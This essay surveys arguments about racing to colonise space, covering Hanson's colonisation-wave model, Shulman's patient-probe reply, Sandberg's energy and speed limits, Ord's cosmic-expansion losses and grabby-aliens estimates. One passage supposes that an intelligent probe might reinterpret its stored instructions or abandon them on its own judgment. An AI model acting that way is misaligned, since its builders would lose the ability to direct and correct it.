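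Growing lineages also disappear from the edge. Suppose a colony waits 40 years but sends its 64 seeds only 25 light-years. Two survive on average, so the lineage doubles every generation, but it advances at only 28% of light speed. Relatives that send their seeds 30 light-years average only one survivor but pull ahead. Hanson therefore concludes that G equals 1 at a stable edge, meaning that on average just one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, however many it launches.

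With losses this heavy, colonists at the edge would give up a lot for tougher seeds. If seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year and only one in a trillion survives, halving the failure rate lets one in a million survive, which makes each tougher seed worth a million ordinary ones.

Hanson finds that competitive colonists generally wait to launch until growth at their star begins to slow. In the example, those that launch after only 20 years advance at barely half the top speed, because their few seeds can't fly far. Hanson suggests that people may have the same reason to stay in the solar system until economic growth there slows, though his assumption of unchanging technology is least realistic at the start.

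*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about separate civilisations, without relying on competition within them. Fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones. The volume a civilisation settles grows with the cube of its speed, so one that expands at 90% of the speed of light fills 27 times as much space in the same time as one that expands at 30%.

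In *Against the Empire* (2008), Ćirković doubts that civilisations would expand like this. He argues that interstellar travel will never be cheap, and that an arms race would use up resources a civilisation wanted for its real goals. He calls Hanson's scenario "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism", and thinks a civilisation that can foresee it so early has every reason to avoid it. But, as with a ban on distant colonies, this restraint could fail if a single group left anyway.

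### Life behind the edge

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the edge. To describe colonists there, Hanson uses a second equation:

U = max (G × Q × U′)

U is the value to a lineage of landing a seed at a particular place and time, and U′ is the value of landing where and when the next generation does. Q is the chance that a seed finds its target star unoccupied. At the edge of settlement, every target is unoccupied, so Q is 1. If only one seed in four finds a free star, each colony must deliver four seeds to replace itself. Colonists behind the edge therefore stay longer at each star and send out more seeds. If all seeds have the same hardness, later generations also send them more slowly. On average, each generation falls further behind the edge.

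In his 2008 chapter on the same subject, Hanson describes life at the edge as "rapacious and hardscrapple", because colonists who spend resources on luxuries lose their place. Those at the edge use up a star's most accessible materials and don't care what happens there after their seeds have left. Those who have fallen behind take even greater risks. They would trade a middling speed for a gamble between a much higher and a much lower one, since only luck could return them to the front.

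If everyone behaved this way, the region behind the edge would contain little except wrecked seeds and abandoned colonies. Hanson compares it to a forest after a wildfire has burned the kindling and left the thick trunks almost untouched. The trunks represent resources that can't support rapid growth, which slow colonists might use in a second wave. If the second wave moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would at any time have reached about half the volume, because 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson says leaving out such slower waves may be the most serious gap in his 1998 analysis.

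The 2008 chapter also describes an outcome in which colonies leave a few settlers behind after launching their seeds. This slows a colony very little, so competition selects only weakly against it. The settlers could develop their star and repopulate abandoned ones nearby, turning the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". They could also defend it with few resources. Because the race rewards their ancestors only for speed, it hardly affects what the settlers value, and Hanson thinks their way of life could be almost anything. A slow civilisation that arrived later would still find the stars occupied, though its neighbours might be pleasant.

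Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, and he offers the analysis partly as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios. He also acknowledges an important difference from recent history, in which people far behind a frontier have often competed well with those on it because they benefited from economies of scale. He assumes that neighbouring stars would gain little by pooling their efforts.

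### Expanding first and deciding later

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 that a civilisation could compete to settle space without giving up its values. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do almost exactly what the Locusts did until they had settled the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then use their resources to make people happy.

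To do this, every Eudaimonian probe would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. It would already need an AI system, star charts and a vast library of technology, so the instructions might take up only a billionth more storage. Most of a probe's mass would be engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. Shulman therefore guessed that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. While a Locust probe travelled 10 billion light-years, a Eudaimonian one would fall behind by

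10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years

Light covers that distance in less than four days. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would affect the result much more. The guess could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. If the penalty were 500 times larger, the Eudaimonian probe would be five light-years behind, only a little more than the distance from the Sun to the nearest other star.

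But the Eudaimonians have to postpone almost everything they care about. If building happy societies along the way slowed their advance by 1%, they would be 100 million light-years behind at the end of the same journey. Shulman's argument doesn't help a civilisation whose values require it to live slowly now, or to leave other stars untouched.

A more cautious civilisation, which doesn't yet know what it wants, could still take part. Shulman suggested that its probes might carry an instruction to obey later orders. If the civilisation trusts them to obey, it can claim a star first and decide what to do with it later. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach a star 1,000 light-years away in about 1,010 years. If the people at home debated for a century after launch before sending an order at the speed of light, the order would arrive only about 90 years after the probe.

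#### Why a tiny handicap might never matter

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so the reachable universe, meaning the region that a probe launched now could ever reach, is finite. Sandberg puts its edge about 15 billion light-years away, measured by today's distances. Over that distance, a probe with Shulman's penalty of one part in a trillion would trail by only about 0.015 light-years. If territory were unlimited, any handicap would be decisive, because the gap would keep growing. The same probe would trail by a trillion light-years after travelling a trillion trillion, and faster civilisations would surround slower ones and take everything beyond them.

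A civilisation's purposes might also change as it spreads. Living things pass on copying errors, and in a race any error that made a colony care more about speed would tend to spread. Shulman replied that computers can store several copies of a message and correct any that disagree. Suppose a stored instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in each generation. With hops of 30 light-years, as in the fastest strategy in the table, a lineage would need about 333 million generations to travel 10 billion light-years, so corruption would be almost certain. If each probe carried three independent copies and used the version that most of them agreed on, two would have to fail in the same generation. The chance of that over the whole journey would be about 0.1%.

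This protects a lineage from accidents, but it might not stop an intelligent probe from reinterpreting its instructions, or from deciding that something it learned justifies abandoning them. Every copy would also inherit any flaw in the original, as with Forethought's nightwatchman.

#### Hanson's answer

Hanson largely agreed that a group with a large share of the early edge could end up with much of whatever resources the race had not used up. But the group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and hold back from using any star for its own purposes until the colony there was too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that designing a machine to be patient is a different problem from finding a person who already is.

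A commenter asked why anyone would build such distant purposes into a probe, when a simple replicator would be easier to make and the builders would gain nothing. Shulman thought the simple replicator might attract less support. The first launches would take an enormous effort, and people are more likely to contribute to something that promises them defence, knowledge or a future they value than to a machine that only copies itself.

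Even if the Eudaimonians were perfectly patient, they might still lose much of what they hoped to use under Shulman's plan. The Locusts would take whole solar systems apart for a tiny chance of returning to the front. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too, as long as it won them more than it destroyed, but they would stop as unclaimed stars became scarce. Locusts would be willing to burn an entire galaxy to travel slightly faster, which Eudaimonians who wanted to live there wouldn't do. If burning more always won more territory, the Eudaimonians couldn't keep up without destroying the resources they were racing to claim.

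### How much of the universe a race would use up

Sandberg's study of space races gives the most detailed answer to how much speed would cost. A civilisation starts with a fixed stock of resources, turns a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is then

v = √(1 − f²)

A smaller f means fewer probes but more energy for each one. The table applies this formula to a journey of 10 billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

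| Share of resources turned into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival after a light signal sent at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | about 1.5 billion years |
| 10% | 99.5% | about 50 million years |
| 1% | 99.995% | about 500,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99.99995% | about 5,000 years |

Going from the third row to the fourth takes about ten times as much energy per probe and shortens the journey by only 0.005%. That would be a waste for most purposes, but the faster probe arrives 495,000 years before its rival, which is enough to win the star if the first arrival keeps it.

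Other physical limits would probably stop the contest before it went much further. At these speeds even thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that it would heat a one-metre cubic probe to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, though a long, thin probe could go faster. A grain of dust could destroy a small probe. Probes also have to slow down when they arrive. At the start of braking from 87% of the speed of light, a probe with a perfect engine needs a total mass 3.7 times its payload, while Sandberg's formula gives a ratio of about 64,000 for a fusion rocket.

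Once probes reach the highest speed they can survive, extra energy brings no benefit. Sandberg finds that a civilisation could reach that speed using a very small fraction of the resources it stood to gain. Even if probes could travel at the speed where radiation left over from the Big Bang begins to produce new particles when it hits them, each would need about 100 million times as much energy as one launched at 87% of the speed of light. He has argued elsewhere that the solar system could supply the slower launches, so at worst the faster ones would require the resources of 100 million solar systems. By his estimate the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars, so the launches would use about one part in 100 trillion of its resources.

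Sandberg's probes also fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are few generations for selection to act on. Hanson instead assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in one voyage. Which assumption is right could depend on dust. If a probe hits one fatal grain on average during a journey, about three probes are needed to expect one survivor. A journey ten times as long requires about 22,000 probes, and one thirty times as long requires about ten trillion. Sandberg says that beyond some distance the losses rise so steeply that direct flight becomes impractical. Colonists would then have to stop often, as they do in Hanson's model.

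Sandberg describes two situations in which a race could consume almost any amount of resources. Colonists might launch enormous numbers of probes to get a few through a dangerous region, or rivals who had all reached the speed limit might keep adding probes to improve their chances of arriving first. He also warns that colonists without ground rules could waste resources by using them too early. He and two colleagues have argued that the same energy could do far more in the much colder universe of the distant future. If so, burning it now might lose nearly all of its value.

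#### The debate over near-light speeds

Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recently disagreed online about whether a race to settle space would waste much. Dai thought settling space was closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses something they share, than to a contest over a fixed total. Greenblatt tentatively thought a civilisation could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed with a tiny fraction of its resources, so using more wouldn't help.

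Dai replied with a language model's explanation that colonists would have to use almost all their available matter for propulsion, because the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Another participant objected that the explanation contained no estimate. Each gain in speed is smaller than the last, and most of the matter in the universe lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies. By the time colonists had harvested that matter, the front of the expansion might be too far away to benefit.

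Dai accepted that the explanation was inconclusive and moved to a different argument. Colonists could gain an advantage by sending more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones. He illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much to spend, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. Player A ends up with

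(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

where a is A's spending and b is B's. The best choice for both, given what the other does, is to spend 0.25. They then divide the second galaxy equally, as they could have done for nothing, and each has 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. The contest has destroyed a quarter of the total.

That fraction depends on how much there is to win and how often the players compete. If they raced once for 1,000 galaxies, each would use up the half galaxy it started with, but together they would lose only one galaxy in 1,001. If they then had to use up each new galaxy to compete for the next, they could lose most of what they won. Dai thought this could happen if probes could fly only about ten times the usual distance between galaxies and colonists could quickly convert a star's matter into energy. Colonies in the middle would then always have new targets within range.

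An older online essay argued for heavy losses on different grounds. It proposed probes that gathered gas and dust in flight and used it to build more probes. To accelerate the material they kept to their own speed, they would have to throw the rest backwards, so the first probes through would use much of what they passed as rocket fuel. A commenter replied that going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes a great deal of energy and saves very little time, so a probe flying straight at the lower speed might beat a faster one that detoured to collect fuel.

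One participant in the newer debate had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but now put the chance at about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson had never estimated what fraction a race would destroy, despite titling his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". That fraction could be less than a millionth if colonists used only the starlight that reached them during the race. At nearly the speed of light, a race across the Milky Way would last about 100,000 years, while the Sun should shine for another five billion.

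He also thought probes could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave selection little time to produce anything like Locusts. He was less confident about journeys between galaxies. He still considered very wasteful settlement plausible, perhaps because rivals would send ever more ships to fight over each new star, and he thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

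## How much a late start costs in space

Even a civilisation with no rivals would lose access to galaxies by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that anything leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, slightly further than Sandberg's figure. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in five billion each year.

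A million years' delay would put only about 0.02% of these galaxies out of reach. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay at first, reaching about a fifth after a billion years. After 10 billion years, four-fifths would be out of reach. After 150 billion, only the 55 galaxies in the Milky Way's group would still be reachable.

A year's delay loses about three galaxies. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the proportion lost matters more than the number. By that measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises a civilisation's chance of surviving until launch by more than one part in five billion. Someone who values every galaxy for its own sake could still call three a year an enormous loss, but would also have to count the galaxies that a failed launch would lose.

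A ship's speed matters far more than its launch date. A civilisation whose ships travel at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as one whose ships travel at nearly full speed. If a million years of research raised a civilisation's top speed from 80% to 81% of the speed of light, it would lose 0.02% of the galaxies it could reach by waiting and gain about 3.8% from the extra speed. Stars would lose little mass during the wait, since Ord notes that less than 0.1% of it ever leaves as starlight.

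These figures depend on the standard theory of dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the universe expand faster and faster. If its effect grows stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart, and a civilisation would have much less time. If its effect weakens enough, there may be no limit to how far a probe can go.

### When a richer rival leaves at the same time

A late civilisation loses much more when it has a rival, because it also loses whatever the rival reaches first. Sandberg begins with two groups that leave the same place at the same time with the same technology. Each knows what the other is doing, and whoever reaches a target first keeps it. The richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every target its rival has chosen and use its extra resources to make each probe faster, so it wins every target.

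A small advantage in resources is enough for one group to arrive first. Suppose one group has 51 units and the other has 49. Each builds probes with a total mass of 10 units and turns the rest into energy to launch them. By Sandberg's formula, the richer group's probes travel at 98.06% of the speed of light and the poorer group's at 97.90%. Over a billion light-years, the richer group's probes arrive 1.7 million years earlier.

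The poorer group could respond by building half as many probes and giving each one more energy. Its probes would then travel at about 99.5% of the speed of light and reach its chosen targets first. If the richer group found out, it could make the same change and still reach those targets first, though it would have to leave others unclaimed initially. The poorer group therefore gains from keeping its plans secret or choosing its targets at random.

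Dust can also limit the richer group's advantage. A probe breaks up if a grain hits it with more energy than holds the probe together. Sandberg expresses this limit as

γ = 1 + km/(Mc²)

where m is the mass of the probe, M is the mass of the grain, c is the speed of light and k is the energy needed to break all the bonds in a kilogram of probe. The speed limit is then c√(1 − 1/γ²). For a diamond probe that hits a grain of 2.5 micrograms, the limit is about 13% of the speed of light if the probe weighs 30 grams, 63% if it weighs a kilogram and 97% if it weighs ten kilograms. Heavier probes can therefore go faster, until the heat from interstellar gas becomes the main danger.

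Once both groups' probes have reached the speed limit, each group can improve its chances of arriving first only by sending more probes. If every probe had the same chance, the group with 49% of the resources would win about 49% of the targets. Sandberg adds that the richer group might still secure the safest targets and leave its rival to gamble on the dangerous ones.

A speed limit also makes a head start more valuable, because nobody who leaves later can overtake. A group with a long enough head start could settle galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of its rival's reach before the rival sets out.

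### Waiting for a faster ship

Leaving first can be a mistake while ships are still improving. Suppose one ship leaves now at speed v1 for a target at distance L, and another leaves d years later at a higher speed v2. The first arrives after L/v1 years and the second after d + L/v2 years. The second arrives first if

d < L(1/v1 − 1/v2)

A journey of 10 light-years takes 100 years at 10% of the speed of light and 80 years at 12.5%. The faster ship therefore arrives first if it leaves less than 20 years after the slower one. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay.

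Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called his version of this reasoning the "wait calculation". He worried about an "incentive trap", in which voyagers stay at home because they expect a later ship to overtake them. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) states the worry more strongly, saying that whenever a probe leaves, a later one with better equipment will arrive sooner. If that were always true, nobody would have a good reason to go first, but Kennedy showed that it eventually stops being true.

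If speed grows by a fraction g each year, waiting a year cuts the travel time by about a fraction g. Waiting helps only while each year of delay saves more than a year of travel, so the best time to leave is when the journey would take 1/g years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result for a journey of 6 light-years with growth of 1.4% a year. The best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey would take 145 years.

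That journey time fits a ship speed that grows by about 0.7% a year. Speed would grow at about this rate if the available energy grew by 1.4% a year, because at these speeds a ship's energy depends on the square of its speed. The table uses the same growth in speed to compare other departure dates.

| Departure, in years from now | Length of journey in years | Arrival, in years from now |
|---|---|---|
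| 0 | about 12,200 | about 12,200 |
| 435 | 585 | 1,020 |
| 535 | 291 | 826 |
| 635 | 145 | 780 |
| 735 | 72 | 807 |
| 835 | 36 | 871 |

Compared with leaving at the best time, leaving a century too early delays voyagers' arrival by 46 years, and leaving a century too late delays it by 27 years. In a later paper on the wait calculation, Kennedy (2013) points out that only the first to arrive can count on a return from their investment. He also notes that voyagers' technology stays the same after they leave, while technology at home keeps improving.

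*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) points out that the growth in speed can't continue once ships approach the speed of light. A ship at half the speed of light covers 6 light-years in 12 years. No later ship can shorten that journey by more than 6 years, so nobody should wait longer than that for a better one.

Hanson uses a similar comparison to conclude that colonists should wait until growth at home slows. A colony that waits can launch more seeds, but each seed is worth less because it arrives later. If the colony's resources grow by 5% a year and a seed loses 1% of its value for each year of delay, waiting a year makes the launch worth about 4% more. Once growth falls below 1%, the colony should stop investing and put all its resources into seeds.

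Hanson shows that this holds at the edge of settlement if seeds face a constant risk per light-year. It also holds throughout a wave of settlement that has reached a steady shape. His model keeps technology fixed, but a civilisation that expects better ships has a further reason to wait.

These arguments might lead every group to wait to leave until technology stopped improving. Sandberg notes that the richer group would then win every target, as in his first case. A poorer group may therefore do better to leave early and in secret, even though its ships are worse. This could work only if later ships were too slow to overtake them.

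### Gathering nearby resources first

In another of Sandberg's examples, a poorer group reaches a distant target first by delaying its departure. Two groups divide the resources of one solar system, and both head for a target 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of the resources, leaves at once at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. If the poorer group also left at once, it could travel at only 55% of the speed of light and would arrive after 361 years.

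Instead, the poorer group first spreads through nearby space at 55% of the speed of light. It gathers 0.004 of a solar system's resources from each cubic light-year, which is about the density of stars near the Sun. After t years it has collected

(4π/3) × 0.004 × (0.55t)³

solar systems' worth of resources, which it spends on faster probes. The table follows Sandberg's formula, which ignores the short distance the group has already travelled.

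| Years spent gathering | Resources gathered, in solar systems | Speed of final journey, as a share of light speed | Total years to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 67% | 303 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 86% | 240 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 98.5% | 215 |
| 20 | 22 | 99.9% | 220 |
| 40 | 178 | nearly 100% | 240 |

Sandberg gives a best time of 214 years, 26 years ahead of the richer group. The plan works only if the poorer group gathers resources for between about 7 and 40 years. With less time it can't build up enough speed, and with more it gives the richer group too long a head start.

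The calculation assumes that the group can use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg says a long delay might defeat the plan, and he and a colleague had earlier estimated the delay at about 40 years. That would use up the group's whole margin on a 200-light-year trip but would hardly matter on a trip of two million light-years, where a rival travelling at 83% of the speed of light would take about 400,000 years longer than light.

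The richer group also has to make the serious mistake of not claiming the nearby stars first. It could have sent faster probes to claim them, then set out for the distant target with even more resources. The poorer group leaves late for the distant target but wins because it reached the nearby stars first.

### Claiming the solar system

The nearest unclaimed resources are in the solar system. A country with a temporary technological, economic or military lead could make it permanent by claiming them, as Davidson argues in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. Capturing all of the Sun's energy might raise output about a billionfold, if there were enough raw materials to use it. The country might then be strong enough to control the resources beyond the solar system too.

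Davidson is unsure whether the leader would take everything. A country with 60% of world output might get only about 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals realised that letting it take more would leave them at its mercy. In that case, space would make an existing lead permanent but wouldn't increase it. The leader might reduce resistance by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. A first-mover advantage might also give it almost everything.

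Whether an early start in space gives a large advantage probably depends on how fast industry there can grow. Suppose the leader starts with 60 machines and its rivals start with 40, and both sides' machines build more machines at the same rate. If both sides start together, the leader still has 60% of the machines when nothing is left to claim. If machines double every year and the leader starts five years earlier, it has 48 times as many as its rivals when they begin, or about 98% of the total. If machines double only every 20 years, the same head start raises its share to 64%.

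Current law would not prevent a leader from doing this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds every major space power, forbids countries to acquire the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty over them, using them or occupying them. But it allows all countries to explore and use space, and it leaves open who owns material that a miner has removed.

Since 2015, American law has let citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners introduced in 2020, state that extraction does not in itself amount to claiming territory. The accords, which China and Russia have not joined, also provide for temporary "safety zones" around space operations.

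The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat resources in the solar system as the common heritage of humanity and have countries share the benefits fairly. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it, so it offers latecomers little protection.

The Outer Space Treaty bars a fast adopter from owning an asteroid, but under American law the adopter's companies could mine one until nothing useful remained. The treaty reserves no share for countries that arrive later, and any party can leave it on a year's notice.

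Satellite orbits offer a better precedent for slow adopters. Countries generally get orbital positions and radio frequencies first come, first served, through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. But in 1988 its members agreed to reserve at least one position for every country, including those with no satellites. A similar rule for energy and minerals in space could protect latecomers' shares, but countries would have to agree on it before the leader had taken most of these resources.

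### Rivals from other worlds

Civilisations that have never met can't agree to reserve anything for each other. Sandberg supposes that they appear at random, at an average rate λ per unit of space and time, and expand until they meet. The typical distance at which they meet is proportional to λ^(−1/3), so if civilisations are a thousand times rarer, they meet ten times further away.

He concludes that a civilisation should concentrate on targets at about that distance. Space nearer home contains fewer resources and will probably still be free later, while rivals will probably have taken anything much further away. If the meeting distance lies beyond the reachable universe, the civilisation doesn't need to hurry.

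A civilisation that starts slightly late still loses little territory if its rivals are far away. Suppose two civilisations are 2 billion light-years apart and expand at almost the speed of light. If both start now, they meet halfway. If one starts a million years late, the border moves half a million light-years towards it, ignoring the expansion of the universe. With rivals at the same distance on every side, the late starter would lose roughly 0.15% of its territory, several times Ord's figure for the same delay without rivals. If it waited 2 billion years, the rivals would arrive about when it set out.

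A slow civilisation might have little warning of a fast-expanding rival, because light from the rival's first settlements would arrive only shortly before the rival did. If the rival started a billion light-years away, the warning would last a billion years if it expanded at half the speed of light, about 111 million years at 90%, and about 10 million years at 99%. Ord adds that a rival could hide its approach by delaying any activity visible from far away.

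In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson calculates the distance to the nearest visible civilisation from how often civilisations appear and how fast they expand. If they expand very quickly, the expected number visible to any observer may be less than one, however far the observer looks, so seeing none is weak evidence that none is expanding towards us.

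Hanson and three colleagues took the argument further in a 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "loud" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the regions it occupies and prevents others from arising there. Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, since many stars will last far longer than the Sun. They argue that this is because loud civilisations will fill most of space before many later ones can evolve.

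By the paper's estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and humans might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than 0.2% of the galaxies Ord says humans could reach, so most of those galaxies would go to others even if humans left at once. The estimates rest on several uncertain assumptions, including how many unlikely steps evolution had to take on Earth.

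### Claiming now and using later

A civilisation may want to claim resources quickly even if it has no wish to use them soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations might be "aestivating", a word for animals' summer sleep, until the universe gets colder. Erasing one bit of information in a computer takes at least

E = kT ln 2

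of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will reach its minimum, and the same energy could then support about 10³⁰ times as much computation. On this estimate, the mass of the Earth alone could eventually support more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

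Ord cautions that other limits might apply long before a civilisation achieves the full gain, since no one knows how to build a computer that works at such temperatures. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019) raised the more basic objection that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe still contains plenty of ordered matter that could absorb the disorder a computer produces, and erasing a bit this way doesn't become more efficient as space cools. If they are right, a civilisation gains much less by waiting.

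Even if the gain is real, a civilisation can collect it only if it still has its resources at the end. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation would first expand, then leave automated systems to guard what it had claimed. These systems would need enough spare copies to survive accidents over trillions of years. They would also have to stop the civilisation's own members from using resources early, so the civilisation would need to settle its internal disputes before going to sleep.

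The guards would have far more equipment at hand than an invader, but the invader could call for help, which would grow as its message spread through space. Sandberg and colleagues think the result would depend on how much the invader lost in transport. Two mature civilisations that met at a border would have nearly equal resources. Each could threaten to destroy its own resources before the other captured them, and the expansion of the universe would eventually separate the two civilisations.

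A civilisation that stayed at home and waited would save the effort of expanding, but one that had already expanded might take its resources in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that if a civilisation evolved inside a guarded region, the guards might forbid it to launch self-replicating probes, so it could lose its chance to settle space however quickly it developed the technology.
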